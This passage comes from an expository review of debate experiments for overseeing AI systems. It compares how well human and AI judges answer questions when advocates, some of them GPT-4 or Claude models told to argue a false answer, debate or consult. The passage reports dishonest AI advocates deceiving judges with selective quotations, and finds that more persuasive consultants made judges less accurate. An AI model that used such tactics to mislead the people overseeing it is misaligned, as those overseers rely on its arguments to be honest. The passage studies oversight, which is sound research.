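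A judge can try to protect herself by asking direct questions. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation exercise about the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask direct questions never learned about the fault. People are far more likely to reveal such information when asked, although some lie instead. But a skilled advocate can answer a question with another palter, such as the quotation about the spring delivery in the lighthouse case.

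Rogers and colleagues found that people regard a palter as especially unethical when it answers a direct question, so a negotiator who palters takes a risk. The other person may later discover the truth and refuse to deal with him again. An advocate does not face that risk if he will never meet the judge again, or if the judge will never learn the correct answer.

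## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

Four studies published between 2022 and 2024 tested how much arguments from both sides help a judge answer questions about a short story the judge has not read. All four took their questions from QuALITY and let the advocates read the whole story. In the two later studies, judges saw only the advocates' arguments and the passages they quoted. In the two earlier ones, judges could also look at the story, for a few minutes at most.

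In verified quotation, software copies quotations from the story or checks them against it, so judges can trust that the quotations are accurate. This guarantees only the wording of a passage, and an advocate can still lie in the rest of the argument.

Some of these studies used AI models as advocates or judges. The models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, were among the strongest of 2023 but are far weaker than those of 2026.

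### Two studies that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for one of two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a correct answer and 50 cents for each they persuaded of a wrong one.

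The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story before answering. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations from both sides, and the rest saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations, but adding the arguments did not raise accuracy further (71.7%).

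Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more quotations. Every ten extra words raised an answer's share of the votes by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra quotation by about 4.2. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers were about equally long, so length didn't indicate which answer was correct. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. These judges were as accurate as those who used the arguments.

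The two writers in this study worked separately, so neither could point out flaws in the other's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had new writers rebut the existing arguments. The researchers chose the 16 most accurate judges from a pilot group of 32 and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could also decline to answer. They could expect to earn more by answering if they were at least 60% sure under one payment scheme, and at least 75% sure under the other. The table shows their answers after they had seen the material from both rounds.

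| When it paid to answer | What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| At least 60% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| At least 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| At least 75% sure | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scheme. Under the first, judges who read them were more often confidently wrong, though this too could have been chance.

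The result may have arisen because the judges did not need much help. Those who saw only the story and the quotations were right in 81% of the cases they answered. Some questions also asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the researchers suspected that the wrong answers to these were partly defensible. Poor writing probably does not explain the result. The researchers read all the arguments and rebuttals for four of the stories and gave them average scores above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

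### Skilled human debaters and a judge without the story

Michael and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, did not let the judge read the story. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotations, so two debaters could together quote at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could question them and decide when to end the debate.

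Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters won 16% of their debates.

Judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which extra evidence from one side did not make a trusting judge more accurate.

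One pair of transcripts shows the difference. The researchers picked it to illustrate their result, so it is not typical. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans, and the judge must decide why. The correct answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the false one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. In both the debate and the consultancy, the dishonest advocate quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is accurate and seems to prove the false answer.

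The judge in the consultancy heard only from the dishonest side and chose the wrong answer. The judge in the debate put 70% on the false answer after the opening statements. The honest debater then pointed out that this conversation came before Pashkov betrayed the Cubans, and quoted a passage in which he plants in a stolen car an invoice taken from them. The judge noticed that the opponent had not disputed any of this and finished with 99% on the correct answer.

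Some of the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy may come from practice, which is a weakness of the comparison apart from its size. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy format only in June. By the time the team was holding regular feedback sessions, participants had plenty of experience of human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. The researchers' check for differences between judges does not correct for this difference in experience.

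The two best judges, who both co-wrote the study, also had a large influence on the result. They made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. The other judges were right in about 80% of their debates, which suggests that ordinary participants would score below the overall 84%. The 80% cannot fairly be compared with the 74% for consultancies, because the 74% includes any consultancies that the two co-authors judged.

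### Why this study found a benefit and the earlier ones did not

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate helped their judges but not those in the earlier studies. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also could not look at the story at all, so they had to rely on the debaters.

The two sets of experiments also made different comparisons. In the earlier set, some judges read arguments that included quotations, and others saw only the same quotations. The later set compared two opposed advocates with a single advocate, and had no group that saw only quotations. It is therefore possible both that arguments add little to well-chosen quotations and that two opposed advocates choose better quotations than one advocate who may be dishonest.

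Some readers still thought the 2023 result was weak. One critic commented online that the margins of error were wide and that only one comparison among the four settings was significant, at p = 0.04. The critic also suspected that academics would have called debate promising whatever they found. Two of the authors replied that their group had already published the two studies with negative results. They had expected a difference between human debate and human consultancy from the beginning and had treated it as their main test, although they had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

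They also gave reasons why an experiment like theirs might find only a small effect. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. The stories took only about half an hour to read, so the expertise gap was modest. A persistent judge could also keep questioning a consultant until satisfied, which made consultancy a stronger baseline than it might seem.

The reply answers the charges of bias and of picking out one lucky comparison fairly well. But a borderline result is not more certain because the effect is hard to detect. A larger study with different judges provided stronger support, and it also found a difference of about ten points.

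### AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

Michael's team had also tried GPT-4 as an advocate, with human judges. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate had no measurable advantage. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new quoted text per round as the human advocates, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges also rated it much worse than the human advocates at answering its opponent.

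Khan and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, and best-of-N sampling to get better arguments from it without retraining it. The model writes several versions of each argument, and a second model, without access to the story or the correct answer, picks the version it predicts will persuade the judge. In the main test, the debaters and consultants wrote 16 versions of each argument.

The team recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, both well above the 60% baseline. The study used few questions but collected far more judgments than Michael's. Debate also beat consultancy in every smaller preliminary experiment that tested both. Those experiments used different questions and several versions of the debaters.

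The table shows the results of the two studies. The studies used different questions and judges, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Advocates | Judges | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | People | 88% | 78% |
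| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts | AI models | 76% | 54% |

Khan's team tested whether letting the judge ask questions affects accuracy. Judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round or only read a finished transcript. This casts some doubt on one of the three reasons Michael's team gave for their own success, which was that judges could ask questions. However, Michael's pilot debates without questions from the judge had often confused people or ended too early, so questions may matter more when people debate without a fixed number of rounds.

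Judges' confidence in these debates also helped indicate whether they were right. When the researchers excluded judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right about 94% of those. Combining several people's judgments on the same question also raised accuracy in debates, to between 95% and 98% with the best methods. This reduces the effect of one person's lapse, though a misleading argument that fools most of the judges would still win.

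### What the judges missed

Both teams read the transcripts of the cases that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. A case could have more than one cause, so the columns in the table do not add up to 100%.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael: consultancy | Michael: debate | Khan: consultancy | Khan: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
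| Honest advocate made poor use of the evidence | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear point or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| False intuition misled the judge | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |

Michael's judges got only about 25 consultancies and 25 debates wrong, so the 52% represents roughly 13 consultancies and the 46% roughly 11 debates. With so few mistakes, the true share of consultancy mistakes that involve missing evidence could be from about a third to 70%. Khan's team examined 161 mistakes, about 100 of them in consultancies, and found the same leading cause in each format.

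Most of the judges' mistakes in consultancies happened because the decisive passage never came up. A judge could ask for it, but a dishonest consultant could claim that no such passage existed. An honest consultant would sometimes truthfully say the same thing, so the judge could not tell them apart. In the feedback sessions, participants worked out better ways to question a consultant, such as asking for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not quoted. They also suggested presenting the consultant with the best case for the other answer and seeing whether he contradicted himself while attacking it.

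Some judges knew that they might be missing something but did not let this affect their confidence. In one consultancy, a judge remarked in his final decision that "for all i know key ev [evidence] could have been left out", then put 98% on the answer the consultant had argued for. The consultant happened to be honest, so the judge was right. But his high confidence resembles the behaviour of Enke's participants, who knew that a computer had hidden some numbers and often averaged the rest anyway.

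In debates, judges more often chose the wrong answer because the honest debater defended the correct one badly. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest model had failed to quote a passage from the story that would have proved the correct answer or exposed a false claim. Some honest debaters also damaged their case by saying something false, and Michael's team describes at least one who lied deliberately, believing it would help. Judges usually turned against debaters they caught lying, so a false statement could make an honest debater lose.

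Michael's judges also stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could reply to the other. In another 8%, they changed their minds and stopped at once, so neither debater could respond to their new reasoning. The scoring rule encouraged them to continue when another round would be useful, but it did not compensate them for the extra time and effort. They were also overconfident. When they gave an answer a probability of at least 95% in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Michael's team suggests requiring an extra round after the first one and whenever a judge changes their mind.

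Among the four ways to mislead a judge, selective evidence appears to have caused the most mistakes in these experiments. Michael's team attributed only 8% of mistakes in each format to rhetoric and style. That may be too low, because a reader who knows the story can spot a missing quotation more easily than they can tell whether confident wording swayed the judge. The two teams also differ widely on false intuition, and much of that difference may come from how they classified mistakes.

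### Why persuasiveness had opposite effects

Khan and colleagues tested how advocates' persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. They made 20 debaters from four language models, varying the number of drafts and whether the debater revised its argument after criticism. The debaters competed against one another before an AI judge, and each received an Elo rating for persuasiveness. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. In consultancies, however, AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

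In debates, every model was more persuasive on the true side than on the false side, and the gap was wider for more persuasive models. Khan's team takes this as support for the premise that telling the truth is easier than lying, at least on these questions. For consultancy, the team suggests that training the models to be helpful and honest had already made them argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones. Selecting the most persuasive drafts could therefore improve a consultant's arguments more when it was lying.

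A simple calculation supports part of this explanation. A consultant's persuasiveness is the average of how often judges believe it when it tells the truth and when it lies. Suppose judges believe 90% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones. The overall rate is then 65%, and the judges are right 75% of the time. Now suppose better arguments raise the overall rate to 80%. Even if judges believe every honest consultant, they must also believe 60% of the dishonest ones, and their accuracy falls to 70%.

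If judges already believe most honest consultants, a large enough increase in consultants' persuasiveness must make the judges less accurate. This would happen no matter what made the honest consultants convincing, so the consultancy result does not show that the models discovered new ways to deceive.

As the earlier Elo example showed, more persuasive debaters can make judges more or less accurate, depending on which side's persuasiveness increases more. Only an experiment can show which will happen.

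Judges became more accurate in debate when arguments were selected from 16 drafts, although the team's explanation for consultancy would seem to predict that liars gain more there as well. Scores did vary more among dishonest debaters' drafts, which suggests that selection had more bad ones to remove. Accuracy probably rose because selection also improved the honest opponent's evidence and rebuttals. Consistent with this, the more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and fewer invented ones. But the experiment did not vary the quality of the quotations separately, so it can't show how much they contributed.

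Differences in the models' capability may explain part of the link between debaters' ratings and accuracy. The strongest predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it used. A more capable model may be more persuasive because it understands the story better and finds the passage that refutes a lie, which would raise accuracy even if persuasiveness itself had no effect. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the pattern also appeared when the researchers looked only at two models and varied the number of drafts. However, the link weakened when they used a different model to choose the drafts.

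Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, though the researchers also gave people transcripts from two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60 compared with 141 for the debater in the main test. People judged these debates less accurately, as expected, and the weaker consultants were less able to mislead them. But the two weaker debaters produced almost the same results despite the large difference in their ratings, so what persuades an AI judge may differ from what persuades people.

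The results of Michael's team point in the same direction. When skilled humans replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a different result from an experiment that trained models to argue instead of only selecting their best drafts. When consultants had just one turn, judges were slightly more accurate with stronger consultants, though this could have been chance. The harmful effect may therefore depend on the format and the kind of model as well as on persuasiveness.

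### Whether the quotations do most of the work

Khan and colleagues tested verified quotation by letting AI advocates give an AI judge only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because advocates for the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so adding free argument helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

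This agrees with the first study by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations helped people and arguments did not. Human judges may rely on quotations too. In a survey of 16 of Khan's judges, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them natural to read and because real AI systems use them.

Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who had not read the story could not detect it. Khan's team accepts this limit and expects useful forms of debate to need evidence that the judge can verify, such as passages from trusted sources or experimental data. A judge who has the story's text can check a quotation mechanically. In a dispute about medicine, however, both sides might quote published studies accurately, and the judge would still have to decide which studies were reliable.

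The benefit may also come less from rebuttals than from seeing both sides' evidence. Khan's AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and in the first round the debaters write at the same time, so neither can answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also tested double consultancy, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer. The table shows how it compared with the other formats.

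| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, almost all of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. On the harder questions, this accounted for about five of the nine points, and the remaining nearly four could be due to the exchange between the debaters.

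Rebuttals may matter more to human judges. The honest debater in the *Cool War* debate won partly by explaining when the opponent's quotation occurred, and Michael's and Khan's teams both blamed some lost debates on an honest debater who failed to answer the other side. Their experiments with human judges did not include double consultancy, so they cannot show how much of the ten-point difference came from rebuttals.

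### A gap in access and the quality of the lies

These judges lacked only the text, so a few quotations could often give them what they needed. Michael's team tried to make this harder by choosing questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Judges still reached 84% accuracy after seeing about 3% of a story.

Many expert disputes cannot be settled in this way. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease from a pattern learned over thousands of cases, and no short quotation would convey that pattern to a patient. Michael and colleagues note that debaters may be unable to express some kinds of knowledge briefly, and that the two sides might then produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They hoped that a judge in that position would at least remain unsure, but we cannot rely on this, because their judges were overconfident when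 they felt most certain.

Dishonest debaters may also have lost because they argued badly. Khan's models sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer, although changing the instructions and choosing wrong answers that were easier to defend reduced this. Michael's debaters were better at lying. As consultants they deceived judges in two cases out of five, so their lower success in debates was partly due to having an opponent.

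Michael's team acknowledges that the dishonest debaters may have given up too easily or missed tactics that would have defeated the honest side. Researchers cannot settle this from the transcripts, because they would have to think of the missing tactic and then guess whether it would have worked. Michael's participants were competing for a place on a leaderboard, so they had less reason to search for something like an obfuscated argument than the participants in the OpenAI trials, who set out to find ways to exploit the rules.

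## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks knowledge or starts with a belief

When judges could not read the story, debate helped partly because advocates could quote it to them. In many disputes, the judge has all the documents but doesn't know enough to assess them, or starts with a belief about the answer. Experiments with these judges have given more mixed results.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

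Kenton and colleagues compared judges who lacked a document with judges who lacked knowledge or skill. They used nine sets of questions. In three, only the advocates could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and interpreting images, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. The advocates were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model from 2024. The judges were also AI models, some much weaker than the advocates.

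When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering alone, but all of them did even better when they could read the article. The table shows the results for text questions with nothing hidden.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
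| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think that the weakest judge could not use the arguments and that the strongest had no disadvantage for debate to correct. They regard the two judges in between as the best guide to supervising a more capable system, and the results for these two suggest that debate has a small benefit or none. One p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence for even a small benefit.

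Debate still outperformed consultancy on every type of question, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant's side is assigned at random. Debate can also cause a judge to miss a question she would have answered correctly alone, because it gives her an argument for a false answer she might never have considered.

Judges did about as well after one round as after three. Asking them to reason in writing before deciding either had no clear effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who reasoned for themselves paid less attention to the advocates' better reasoning.

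Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but this link was also weaker here. It was clear when the article was hidden, but on the other text questions the debaters' ratings and the judges' accuracy both varied less. The true side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill only when the article was hidden. Skilled debaters may therefore have helped judges in the earlier experiments mainly by finding the right passage.

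### A critic who knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when debate helps a judge from whom no information is hidden. One model, the proposer, answers a question and defends the answer. A second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison format, the judge hears only the proposer. Neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so the experiment tests how well judges catch honest mistakes rather than how well they resist deception.

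The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

The researchers also read samples of the judges' explanations to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves. The table shows the results for five pairs of models.

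| Debater and judge | Questions | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, proposer only | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7 to +14 points, depending on the judge's instructions | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +16 points | 100% | 100% |
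| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1 point (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | No change | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked less once the critic had given an opinion, tending to summarise that opinion instead of testing it. The researchers conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies answers better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says.

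The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show whether either would be enough by itself. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Hearing the proposer defend an answer made judges more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. The critic gave them specific reasons to refuse, such as an input on which a program would fail. The critic's first statement was enough, since letting both sides reply afterwards left at least 94% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that benefited. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not help as much as adding a critic.

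Judges who benefited scored within three points of the critic's own score, so someone who trusted the critic could have used its opinion without a judge. The judge would matter more if the critic might be lying, but the experiment did not include dishonest critics.

### Liars who argue badly

In 2024 a team at New York University tried to create a much wider expertise gap by asking people who had never programmed to judge questions about computer code. The judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. AI models argued for one or both outputs, and the judge could search the web.

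The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then abandoned the project. The models could not argue competently for the wrong output on easy questions, and models on both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. Claude 3 Opus, the model in the second pilot, refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed those hints. They also gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, but this improved its arguments only slightly.

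The researchers wanted to test whether debate protects a novice from a skilled liar, but the dishonest consultants in their pilots were not skilled, and judges saw through them so often that the researchers no longer considered the setup a fair test. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about debate, but they show why researchers have found it hard to study a very wide gap in knowledge.

A model that agrees to argue for a false answer may not argue for it as well as it can. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, by several of the same researchers, on questions with no correct answer. In that experiment, AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their prior beliefs than against them.

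In experiments that assign sides, a capable model given the false answer usually has to argue against its own belief. Judges might then favour the true side because its debater believes it, even if the truth is no easier to defend. A model that sincerely held the false belief would not have this handicap, and might defend it more convincingly than one that disbelieves it.

### Judges who trust a source that is usually right

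Letting advocates choose which answer to defend avoids half-hearted arguments for answers they know are wrong. In the open formats that Kenton and colleagues tested, the advocate chose the correct answer for 84% of the text questions in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges who heard only this advocate believed it about equally whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the advocate's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

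Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge who hears only the model accepts 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. About 81 of her verdicts are correct, and she approves about 15 wrong answers. Now suppose an opponent argues against the model, and she accepts 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. About 79 of her verdicts are correct, and she approves only eight wrong answers, but she rejects about 13 right answers, up from four. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If a developer is training the model on her verdicts, approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

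People find it hard to do better than simply trusting such a model. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, a language model answered 75% of difficult two-choice questions correctly by itself. People who could chat with it before answering got 69% right. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually correct, and spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate.

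GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them, so their research made them no more accurate than copying GPT-4's answers would have. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer, and took this as support for it. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This reasoning works only if the search would probably have found a contradiction if one existed, which is doubtful when a layperson has 20 minutes to research a surgical question.

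The researchers attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A person who weighs evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in a false answer as she learns more, at least on the logarithmic scale used in the study. The increase therefore suggests that participants misread what they found, unless they initially trusted GPT-4 less than its accuracy justified. Their confidence still rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they were not completely misled. The result is also based on only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

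### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

These results seem to conflict with the earlier findings of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better with a chat assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the assistant and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies contributed to the gains.

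*Confirmation bias* reanalyses 399 of those attempts at the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger assistant. The researchers see this as a sign that participants deferred to the assistant when they did not know the answer.

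The message counts don't prove this, because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult. Longer conversations would then be associated with wrong answers even if each message helped. The pattern also did not appear in the story questions, where participants had only five minutes with a long text and so seldom knew the answer themselves. The assistant may have helped them on those questions.

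Deferral can still produce such a gain, as in the earlier example of a person who beat a model by 16 points. Her advantage is the share of questions she knows (0.4) multiplied by the model's error rate (0.4). If the model's accuracy rose to 95%, her advantage would shrink to two points, and she would still accept every mistake it made on questions she could not answer. A team can therefore outperform its current AI system with a method that will be of little use for supervising a much better one.

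### People who begin with a belief

Judges may also bring beliefs other than trust in the source. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. These participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with sources to cite, and judges could question them over three rounds. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the three rounds.

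| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were right about ten percentage points more often after debates than after consultancies, a similar advantage to that in the hidden-story experiments with human judges. The study had 448 sessions in each format, but from only 68 people. Most of the advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics, it was under five points and could have been due to chance.

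Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that dishonest consultants deceived judges about 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the human consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues. Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges did so in 60% of these sessions and sceptical judges in 39%. Consultants who disagreed with a judge's first answer changed the judge's mind in about 60% of sessions, which does not fit well with Rahman and colleagues' claim that such disagreement frequently triggers resistance.

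Judges' confidence was also less reliable after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so judges who heard one consultant would have scored better by always saying 50%, which gives 0.25.

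The study is a weaker test of false beliefs than its design suggests, because sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else at the start. A person's general views about COVID-19 were therefore a poor predictor of which specific claims they would misjudge. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### When the belief predicts the mistake

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They designed the questions so that a false general belief would lead to a false specific answer. For instance, someone who thinks no telescope has ever captured an image of a black hole should find it easier to believe that scientists gave up trying in 2020.

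Five experiments recruited about 690 people online and kept the responses of 507 after exclusions. Each participant stated a general belief, answered a specific question, and then read one debate or took part in one consultancy. In most of the experiments, participants then answered the same question again. The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and did not know what the participant believed.

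| Format | Judge's general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant 16 points (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it about the same. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate produced (58% to 68%). People with a false general belief improved most, but even after the debate they were wrong more often than right.

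The debate group started with accuracy ten percentage points lower than the other group's, so more of its members had a wrong answer to correct. By the end, the groups differed by about nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so final accuracy alone would not show that debate was better.

It is fairer to compare how often people changed their minds in each direction. In debate, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), and 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it (11%). In consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one (41%), but 18 of the 41 who began with the right answer abandoned it (44%).

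Consultancy therefore corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did. Debate did better because people rarely abandoned right answers. Similarly, mainstream judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues went from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies.

Accuracy changed by 19 points more in debate than in consultancy. These rates suggest that the different starting points account for roughly a quarter to nearly half of that difference. If people in debates had begun at 51.3% and switched at the same rates, they would have finished at about 63%, 14 points above the consultancy group. If people in consultancies had begun at 41.3%, they would have finished at about 47%, ten points below the debate group. The starting points therefore leave ten to 14 of the 19 points unexplained. This estimate assumes that the starting point doesn't affect the switching rates, and it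 relies on small numbers.

Debate may also have helped people answer related questions. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

The questions have weaknesses too. The researchers wrote them without having experts verify the answers, and at least one of the "true" general beliefs is debatable. It states that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

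### AI judges who already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, with less success. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. No other model improved significantly.

The title of their paper says that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. Much of that difference may come from how much each group already knew. The AI judges were right about 80% of the time before reading anything, probably because they had seen the facts in training, so debate could teach them little, while the human judges had much more to learn.

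The researchers gave AI judges false beliefs by writing them into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 13% of the time when told to hold a false general belief, and 8% of the time after reading a debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers instructed the judges to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false answer may have been playing the assigned role, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how a sincerely mistaken judge would respond.

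Rahman and colleagues got a better result with similar methods. Their AI judges with an assigned human-like personality and background were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for judges without them. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models knew.

### Panels of judges

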